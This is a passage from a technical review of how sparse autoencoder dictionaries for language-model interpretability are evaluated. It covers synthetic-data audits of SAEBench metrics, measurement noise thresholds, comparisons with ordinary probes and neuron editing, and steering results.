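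Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents. A theorem in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more specific reason. When two features have overlapping directions, an activation that points partly along the first may contain the first feature or only the second, and an encoder has to compare the two to tell which. Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE, or in a trained BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE, only compares one weighted sum of the activation with a fixed threshold. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can compute the exact probability that a feature is present. It does not apply to TopK, because a TopK latent fires only if its value is among the largest for that input.

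Korznikov and colleagues found that on Gemma-2-2B, partly random TopK dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones, as was the case for the other designs. They conclude that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the simplified data. That inference is weak because it relies on scores they call insufficient. A TopK SAE could recover Gemma's features well in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

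The experiment measured only reconstruction and recovery. It is good evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good dictionary, but it doesn't show whether sparse probing or causal editing would have detected the failure, though a probe for one of the missing features might well have done so.

The artificial data may also be harder than real activations because its features are more crowded. It has 20 features present in 100 dimensions, about three times the density of the 160 active latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But it may be easier because the features occur independently, which Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

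### Artificial data with a hierarchy

SynthSAEBench, which David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso published in 2026, adds some of the missing structure. It has 16,384 features with random directions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The remaining 5,504 are not in any tree. As in real text, a few features are very common and most are rare.

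Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on this data, at two sparsity levels. For each SAE, they report the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent. TopK again scored highest, reaching 0.825 with 100 active latents, while Matryoshka scored 0.309 with 20.

Reconstruction looks like a better metric here than in their own test. For these eight SAEs, the rank correlation between explained variance and recovery is 0.98, where 1 means that both measures put the dictionaries in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The absolute level of explained variance is still misleading, since BatchTopK reached 0.891 with an average similarity of 0.489. So on this data, reconstruction could be used to pick the better dictionary, but not to tell whether that dictionary was good.

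Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test the benchmark scores themselves. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels each, and measured their true quality in two ways. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors with the true directions. The other checks whether latents fire when the matching features are present. He then built artificial versions of three benchmarks:

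- The 92 sparse-probing tasks ask whether a given feature is present in an activation, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- The 60 TPP groups each contain four sibling features from a tree, in place of four professions.
- SCR uses between 9 and 12 pairs of features from different trees, with one as the target and the other as the spurious signal.

The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about the other 12,288 serve as a control, because a good metric shouldn't depend on how well an SAE detects features it has no room for.

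These are the rank correlations between each score and the first measure of quality, the similarity of directions:

| Test | Features used | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | One covered feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| | Combinations of covered and uncovered | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| | One uncovered feature (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
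| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | Covered | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| | Uncovered (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents removed) | Covered | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well in Chanin's audit, which counts a score as valid if it tracks either of two measures of quality. Its correlation with the first measure is +0.70 across 35 dictionaries, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.84, so the relationship is real but its strength is uncertain. The correlation with the second measure is much weaker, at +0.31 for $k=1$. Chanin attributes this to the fact that the probe does not penalize latents that fire too often.

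At $k=16$, almost every trained SAE detects single covered features with an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' average similarity with the true directions ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. A mediocre dictionary can therefore get a near-perfect probing score. Accuracies on real models at $k=1$ are far below this level.

This quality measure depends on the decoder, which sparse probing never uses, so the correlation holds only because ordinary training shapes the encoder and decoder together. Chanin's evidence therefore supports using probing to rank trained SAEs against one another, but it doesn't extend to dictionaries with frozen or random parts.

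The control tasks are less reassuring on other versions of the data. When Chanin made features more frequent or their strengths more variable, the correlation for single uncovered features rose to about +0.7, though including a perfect dictionary and three broken ones tends to raise this figure. He explains that a probe can detect a missing feature through latents for other features that tend to occur with it. In the same way, a real dictionary could score well on concepts it doesn't represent.

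### How a perfect dictionary loses at SCR and TPP

TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents has no detectable relationship with the quality of the decoder vectors and a clearly negative one (−0.69) with firing accuracy. The score also tracks quality better on uncovered features than on covered ones, the opposite of what it should do.

At 10 latents, SCR scores have a correlation of +0.65 with dictionary quality. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, with the true directions as decoder vectors and the true strengths as latent values, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. At 500 latents the correlation is −0.64, so better dictionaries tend to score worse.

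One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary represents the target feature with a single latent and the spurious feature with one or two. Removing 500 of the 4,096 latents takes out about an eighth of the dictionary, and if the target's latent is among them, the classifier loses all the information it was supposed to keep. A worse dictionary spreads the target over many latents, some of which remain. If this is right, the problem should be milder on real dictionaries, where 500 latents are a much smaller share.

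SCR's result at 10 latents also varies with the data. On three modified versions of SynthSAEBench, the correlation was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. Chanin considers this variation too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and random orderings of five items would produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. The small number of SAEs could easily explain some of the variation.

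Chanin could not test RAVEL this way because RAVEL's edits require a language model that answers questions. So only one of the two scores central to the random-baseline debate, sparse probing, has passed a check against known features.

### Scoring the same dictionary five times

A valid score is still of little use if it varies a lot between runs. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary and changed only the evaluation's random seed, so any spread in the results is measurement noise.

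From the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs, he calculated how far apart two dictionaries must score, with one run each, before the gap is significant at the 95% level. A difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Since five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

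| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Default probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
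| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At $k=1$, the sae-probes version can detect differences about a ninth as large as the smallest the default version can detect. Chanin attributes this to sae-probes having more tasks and a cross-validated classifier. TPP at 10 latents is useless on this dictionary, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is larger than the score itself.

RAVEL's cause score varied by 0.019 across runs and its isolation score by 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001, so when one score rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. Training seems to produce a mask with a different compromise in each run, sometimes changing more of the intended answers and sometimes protecting more of the others. The two scores from a single run are reliable only to within about 0.07, which limits how much they can help to explain an average near 0.5.

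These thresholds differ between dictionaries. For default probing at $k=1$, the same formula gives 0.016 on the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary, 0.024 on one for GPT-2 small and 0.012 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. A gap of 0.03 would therefore count as reliable on these three dictionaries but not on the first.

### Is 0.72 better than 0.69?

In Korznikov and colleagues' main probing comparison, the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the frozen decoder scored 0.692. The gap of 0.029 is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035, so by that standard one evaluation of each dictionary couldn't establish which is better.

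Both scores are averages over three seeds, however, which reduces the noise. For an average of $S$ runs on each side, Chanin's formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^{*}_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

With three runs this is about $2.3\,s$. (Chanin prints a multiplier of 1.6, which doesn't follow from the formula.) For $s = 0.009$, the smallest reliable difference is 0.020. If evaluation noise were the only problem, three runs would be enough to conclude that the trained SAE scored higher.

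The actual spread was larger, with the trained SAE's probing score having a standard deviation of 0.026 over the three seeds. Noise of 0.009 would account for only about 12% of that variance, so most of it must come from elsewhere. The natural explanation is that retraining an SAE from a different random start produces a different dictionary. The paper doesn't specify what its seeds vary, but if they include retraining, repeating the evaluation more often would hardly help, and researchers would need to train more SAEs instead.

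Evaluation noise limits what we can conclude about two particular dictionaries. Variation between training runs matters when we compare two methods, because a single SAE may score well by luck. The claim that frozen decoders match trained ones compares methods, so it is subject to this variation.

The variation in the editing scores is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 on RAVEL, and its soft-frozen counterpart had one of 0.038. Chanin's repeated evaluations on the same layer of the same model varied by 0.001 to 0.003. Vafaii and colleagues retrained BatchTopK SAEs from five different starts and found a spread of only 0.003 to 0.005. Neither repeated evaluation nor retraining seems to add enough noise to produce 0.049, so something else in Korznikov and colleagues' setup probably varied between runs.

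If the true spread were 0.005, three runs could detect a gap of about 0.011. The BatchTopK soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 would still be tied with the trained SAE's 0.720, but the JumpReLU soft-frozen decoder's 0.739 would be reliably higher than the trained SAE's 0.722. The fully frozen decoders clearly trail at either level of noise, by more than 0.13 on this layer.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

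Most papers on SAE design compare a new variant with a fairly similar old one. To see which scores can distinguish such similar designs, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, differing only in how many nested widths each training step sampled. He trained each variant from three random starts and scored it at regular intervals during training.

He then split the variance of each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and changes between snapshots within a run. Some of the change between snapshots is real improvement, since the SAEs were still training. The table gives the shares for some of the scores.

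| Score | Between variants | Between training runs | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Default probing, $k=1$ | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

In simulations with pure noise, the share between variants exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Three of the seven measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, and a fourth is the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

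For default probing at $k=1$, the variance between training runs was 14 times the variance between SAE variants. A different variant won with each of the three random starts. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because three random draws from four variants would all differ 38% of the time, but it fits the small variance between variants. Anyone who trained these four SAEs once and ran the default test would have found a winner, but a new random start would probably have produced a different one.

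Nobody knows whether these four variants differ in the quality of their features. If they don't, an accurate score wouldn't separate them, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault in the score. The result shows that most SAEBench scores can't guide small design choices of this kind, but not which scores are wrong.

The scores distinguish SAEs better when the SAEs differ more. Chanin also trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 and 100 active latents, for 1.5 billion tokens each. For each score, he divided the spread between these four SAEs by the jitter from one training snapshot to the next. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for default probing at $k=1$ and 2.6 for RAVEL's disentanglement score. It was only 1.0 and 0.7 for RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores, so the differences between SAEs on these two scores were no larger than the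 jitter.

Different scores also gave mostly consistent rankings of these four SAEs, with an average rank correlation of +0.44. For the similar Matryoshka variants, the average fell to +0.08. The rankings from default probing at $k=1$ and $k=10$ were even negatively correlated, at −0.4, though a correlation over four items is very imprecise.

### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

The long training runs provide another check. A dictionary should improve as it trains, or at least not get worse, and its scores should reflect that. Scores for both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement rose during training for all four SAEs.

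TPP rose when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but with 50 or more it fell for every SAE. At 500 latents, it fell by 0.04 to 0.09 over the run. SCR also fell for all four designs with 50 or more latents. Even at the usual 10 latents, SCR fell by about 0.09 and 0.05 for the two BatchTopK SAEs, which is more than evaluation noise would explain.

The data don't support Chanin's claim that these declines imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He dropped the untrained snapshot from the curves and measured the slopes only after the first 100 million tokens, so the slopes show only how scores change between partly trained and fully trained SAEs. In his tests with a random dictionary, SCR and TPP at 10 latents were close to zero. SCR may therefore rise steeply at the start of training and decline slowly afterwards.

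The test also assumes that later snapshots have better features. Their reconstruction is certainly better, but training could in principle improve reconstruction while making the features worse. For SCR, at least, the artificial data independently support the test's result, since SCR's correlation with true quality was also negative there at large settings.

No TPP setting passes both tests. At the small setting, the score improves with training but has no correlation with the quality of the decoder vectors. At the large settings, it correlates with quality, at up to +0.60, but gets worse with training. Chanin's advice to avoid TPP therefore seems right, even though it isn't clear what is wrong with the metric.

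His advice to avoid SCR is also reasonable, but the case against it is weaker at 10 latents than at 500. At 10, SCR tracked quality on the standard artificial data and did not consistently decline for the Matryoshka designs. The strongest objection at that setting is that a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 imperfect ones.

### Reading the differences in a finetuning paper

Adam Karvonen, the lead author of SAEBench, used these benchmarks to judge a change to SAE training in a solo paper, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025). A language model predicts text less well when an SAE's output replaces the real activation. Karvonen trained SAEs normally, then finetuned them briefly with a loss that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. This removed 20–50% of the loss in prediction quality.

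Finetuning had mixed effects on SAEBench scores. For ReLU SAEs, it substantially improved sparse probing and RAVEL scores but lowered SCR. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL. Karvonen concludes there may be trade-offs between goals of interpretability.

The paper presents these scores only in graphs and mentions no repeated runs. However, each finetuned SAE started as a copy of the SAE it was compared with, so differences between training runs should mostly cancel. That leaves evaluation noise as the main concern, and Chanin's thresholds are about right for judging it.

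By that standard, the TPP results can't support any conclusion. Karvonen removed 20 latents in the main comparison. At that setting, Chanin's 65,000-latent Gemma dictionary scored 0.045, and the smallest reliable difference was 0.063. Finetuning would have to more than double a score that low before a single comparison could detect the improvement.

SCR at 20 latents is more precise, so a change of more than about 0.03 would be a real change in the score. But a drop that large wouldn't show that the dictionary had become worse, because ordinary training also lowers SCR on some designs. The apparent trade-off between SCR and the other scores may only reflect a flaw in SCR.

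In an appendix, Karvonen reports SCR and TPP at whichever number of removed latents gave the best result, and the gains for TopK SAEs look larger there. This choice probably tends to select the least trustworthy settings, because on Chanin's dictionary SCR peaked at 100 latents and TPP at 500, both within the range where scores fell during training.

The ReLU SAEs' improvements on sparse probing and RAVEL are the most believable part of the comparison. RAVEL's threshold is so low that almost any gain visible on a graph would exceed it. A gain in default probing at $k=1$ would have to be a few hundredths to exceed its threshold.

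### Reading the differences in a paper with retrained SAEs

Vafaii and colleagues' October 2026 paper, which Chanin co-authored, is easier to judge because it relies on the two benchmark scores that did best in his audit, sae-probes and RAVEL. It introduces BeFOND, a sparse-coding method with no trained encoder. For each activation, BeFOND guesses which features are present and repeatedly updates that guess, making a feature less likely if an overlapping feature already explains the evidence. Its rule for learning the dictionary also compensates for the slow learning of rare features.

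The paper compares BeFOND with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It reports three training runs for BeFOND and five for each SAE design. The table shows the better of the two SAE designs on each test, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Dictionary size | Probing, $k=1$: BeFOND | Probing, $k=1$: best SAE | RAVEL: BeFOND | RAVEL: best SAE |
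|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.768 ± 0.003 | 0.786 ± 0.002 | 0.731 ± 0.003 |
| 65,000 | 0.776 ± 0.004 | 0.772 ± 0.001 | 0.814 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.005 |
| 131,000 | 0.785 ± 0.002 | 0.773 ± 0.004 | 0.816 ± 0.001 | 0.751 ± 0.003 |
| 524,000 | 0.789 ± 0.002 | 0.774 ± 0.002 | 0.827 ± 0.001 | 0.748 ± 0.004 |

BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is between 0.055 and 0.079, at least ten times the spread between training runs, so the scores clearly differ. On probing with one latent, the lead is clear for the two larger dictionaries, but for the smaller ones the gaps of 0.003 and 0.004 are well within the variation between runs. With five latents, the methods differ by at most 0.003 at any size and neither is consistently ahead, so they are best treated as tied.

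Part of the lead on RAVEL could come from better reconstruction, as with the random baselines. Scoring each method with an empty mask would show how much.

Vafaii and colleagues also ran BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, with as many latents as true features. It recovered the true features, including the rarest quarter, better than every SAE they compared it with. So BeFOND both finds known features more accurately on artificial data and gets higher RAVEL scores on a real model. One method is weak evidence for a general link, but RAVEL can't run on artificial activations, so comparisons like this one may be the closest available check on whether its scores track dictionary quality.

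## Comparisons with methods that use no learned dictionary

A random baseline tests whether a dictionary learned anything from training. Testing whether the dictionary is useful requires a comparison with methods that don't use one, because a researcher can often do the same job by training an ordinary probe on the raw activations or by editing the model's own neurons. A trained dictionary could score far above a random one and still score below an ordinary probe, in which case a researcher who only wanted a detector would have no reason to use it.

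A dictionary that loses to an ordinary probe may still have learned something. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. With enough labels, an ordinary probe may extract nearly all of the activation's information about the concept, and then even a perfect dictionary could do little better. The dictionary could still help if a probe on its latents works with fewer or noisier labels, or if the latents are easier to understand.

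### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage with the 113 tasks that later became sae-probes. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and used up to 1,024 training texts per task. Their five baselines all used the activation at the last token:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts
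- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, from dictionaries with between 16,000 and a million.

With this many probes, choosing the winner by test score would reward whichever side had more entries. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who owns a "quiver" of methods and picks one arrow for each task by its score on validation data. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the practitioner's choice and the gain from owning SAE probes are

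$$p^*(P) = \underset{p \in P}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p, \qquad \text{gain} = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P \cup S)} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P)}$$

The gain can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who picks the method with the higher validation score will switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test data.

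An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the quiver of candidate probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Choosing probes by validation score may be a little unfair to SAEs, because each extra probe is another chance to score well on the validation data by luck. But the baselines also did better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly with the best SAE probe.

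### Four harder settings

Ordinary probes work well when the classes are balanced and clean data is plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested four settings in which a dictionary seemed more likely to help.

| Setting | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
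| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The quiver rule doesn't suit the last two settings, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data.

On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of the four settings. The researchers chose them by validation score on as many as 40 tasks, but with very little data several methods often had perfect validation scores, and ties were broken in favour of SAEs. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, which left out covariate shift, also found no overall advantage.

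One latent performed poorly under covariate shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. This makes it a poor detector of the broader concept, though the dictionary isn't necessarily at fault, since the model may represent the English phrase separately.

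The researchers suspected that SAE probes failed under covariate shift because they relied on irrelevant latents. They asked a language model to rank eight latents per task by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but didn't help on a third, and the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

### Advantages that disappeared

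Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each activation component. This baseline is weak because a single component rarely has a meaning of its own.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage and then built a stronger baseline. It learns one direction $q$ for deciding which tokens matter and another, $v$, for reading the concept from them:

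$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when both the SAE probes and the baselines could choose between last-token and whole-text probes, including the new baseline. The paper describes a sample of 60 tasks, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so these changes seem to depend on only a few tasks.

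SAEs also looked useful for finding flaws in datasets. In a task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, the best latent fired mostly on full stops, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. An ordinary probe, run over millions of tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, labels as grammatical. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of CoLA's labels are wrong. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. On these sentences, however, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression was considerably less accurate than both.

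This last result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that fits the labels poorly will disagree with them more often, and disagreeing is correct when a sentence is mislabelled. All three had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

A few of the 113 tasks have flaws that affect any probing score. One latent, which an automated description linked to mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues list this latent as detecting text length, so a high score on those tasks is poor evidence that a dictionary represents news topics.

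### Was the comparison fair to sparse probes?

One objection is that the comparison used a single layer for every task. A model might represent one concept with a few latents at layer 10 and another at layer 30. At the wrong layer, a probe limited to a few latents performs much worse, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals from the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have made the problem worse. A fairer comparison would include every method at several layers. Nobody in the discussion of the paper seems to have measured the effect, but one reply accepted the point in principle and expected the difference to be small.

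A more basic limitation, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, is that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their results also matter less to researchers who use SAEs to find features nobody has thought to label, because an ordinary probe needs labels in advance.

The researchers later wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They still thought the best current case for SAEs was in tasks like finding flaws in datasets. They eventually found the same flaws with their baselines, but SAEs and the existing tools for browsing latents made the work much easier. An ordinary probe might also miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

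### The baselines in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues also write that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks and refer to an appendix for details. The appendix describes a baseline that treats the principal components of 200 million activations as latents. These components reconstruct every activation perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every token. The only baseline score in the appendix is the supervised 0.87 on RAVEL mentioned earlier.

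On sparse probing, by contrast, SAEs beat the baselines in SAEBench. This doesn't contradict the results on the 113 tasks, because SAEBench limits the SAEs and the baselines to the same small number of values. A probe on a few latents does better than a probe on a few activation values, but a probe on the whole activation does better than either. The SAEs' lead over principal components grew as $k$ rose from 1 to 5.

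In another appendix, Karvonen and colleagues compare a trained Pythia-1B with its untrained version. A probe on the whole activation was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, which means that much of what these tasks require is available before training. Sparse probing separated the two models clearly, and SAEs on the untrained model did the same as or worse than probing its raw activation values. Latents that merely detect single words apparently aren't enough to match a trained model on the default tasks as a group.

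SAEs had their clearest win on automated interpretability. The Gemma Scope latents scored consistently higher than neurons, principal components and individual activation numbers.

### Editing neurons instead of latents

For causal editing, Chaudhary and Geiger compared their four GPT-2 small SAEs with both neurons and DAS. They used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, and trained masks to change one of these facts while preserving the other.

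The table shows edits aimed at the country for two of the four SAEs, one from OpenAI and one from Joseph Bloom. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often the model still got the facts right when the SAE reconstructed the activation without any edit.

| Layer | What the mask swaps | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Facts left without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
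| 1 | Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| 1 | DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| 1 | OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| 1 | Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| 5 | Neurons | 97 | 49 | 73 | 100 |
| 5 | DAS directions | 98 | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| 5 | OpenAI SAE | 88 | 53 | 70 | 88 |
| 5 | Bloom SAE | 79 | 48 | 64 | 77 |

The other two SAEs, from Apollo, scored between 44 and 59 on the same edits. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE could match the neurons and that none came close to DAS.

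The neurons are probably a weaker baseline than their score of about 70 suggests. In layer 1, the mask for "country" swapped 89% of them, which is close to replacing one city with another completely. A complete replacement always changes the country, and it keeps the continent whenever both cities are on the same one. If 46% of the pairs share a continent, complete replacement would score 73 without separating country from continent. The edits aimed at the continent fit this explanation, since their mask swapped only 12% of the neurons and left 97% of the countries unchanged, but only 48% of the continents came out as intended.

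The SAEs' results look much the same, except that reconstruction loses some of the model's knowledge. Their masks swapped roughly two thirds of the active latents, and the country edits succeeded about as often as the model still recalled the facts after reconstruction without any edit. Poor reconstruction therefore seems to explain most of the Bloom SAE's deficit. Edits with the OpenAI SAE left the continent unchanged four or five points more often than edits to the neurons did, but with about 320 test edits per target, this is weak evidence that the SAE separates the facts better.

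The high DAS scores suggest that the model stores the two facts in separate directions, which neither the neurons nor the SAEs isolated. The scores may be inflated, though, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities. In the original RAVEL experiments, which covered many more attributes, multi-task DAS averaged only 0.60 on entities not used in training.

### Steering

Latents are also used for steering, which means pushing a model to bring up a concept, such as baseball, while it answers an unrelated request. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model rated how well each answer included the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than adding the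 difference between the average activations with and without the concept. This difference was also among the best methods for detecting concepts. The supervised methods had an advantage because they learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAEs relied on existing descriptions of their latents.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also gave SAEs labelled data. It matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting was still better. A random sample of latents with their existing descriptions did about as badly as SAE latents did in AxBench.

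The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so they were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone. Some latents in a dictionary may therefore steer well, even if a typical latent with its usual description doesn't.
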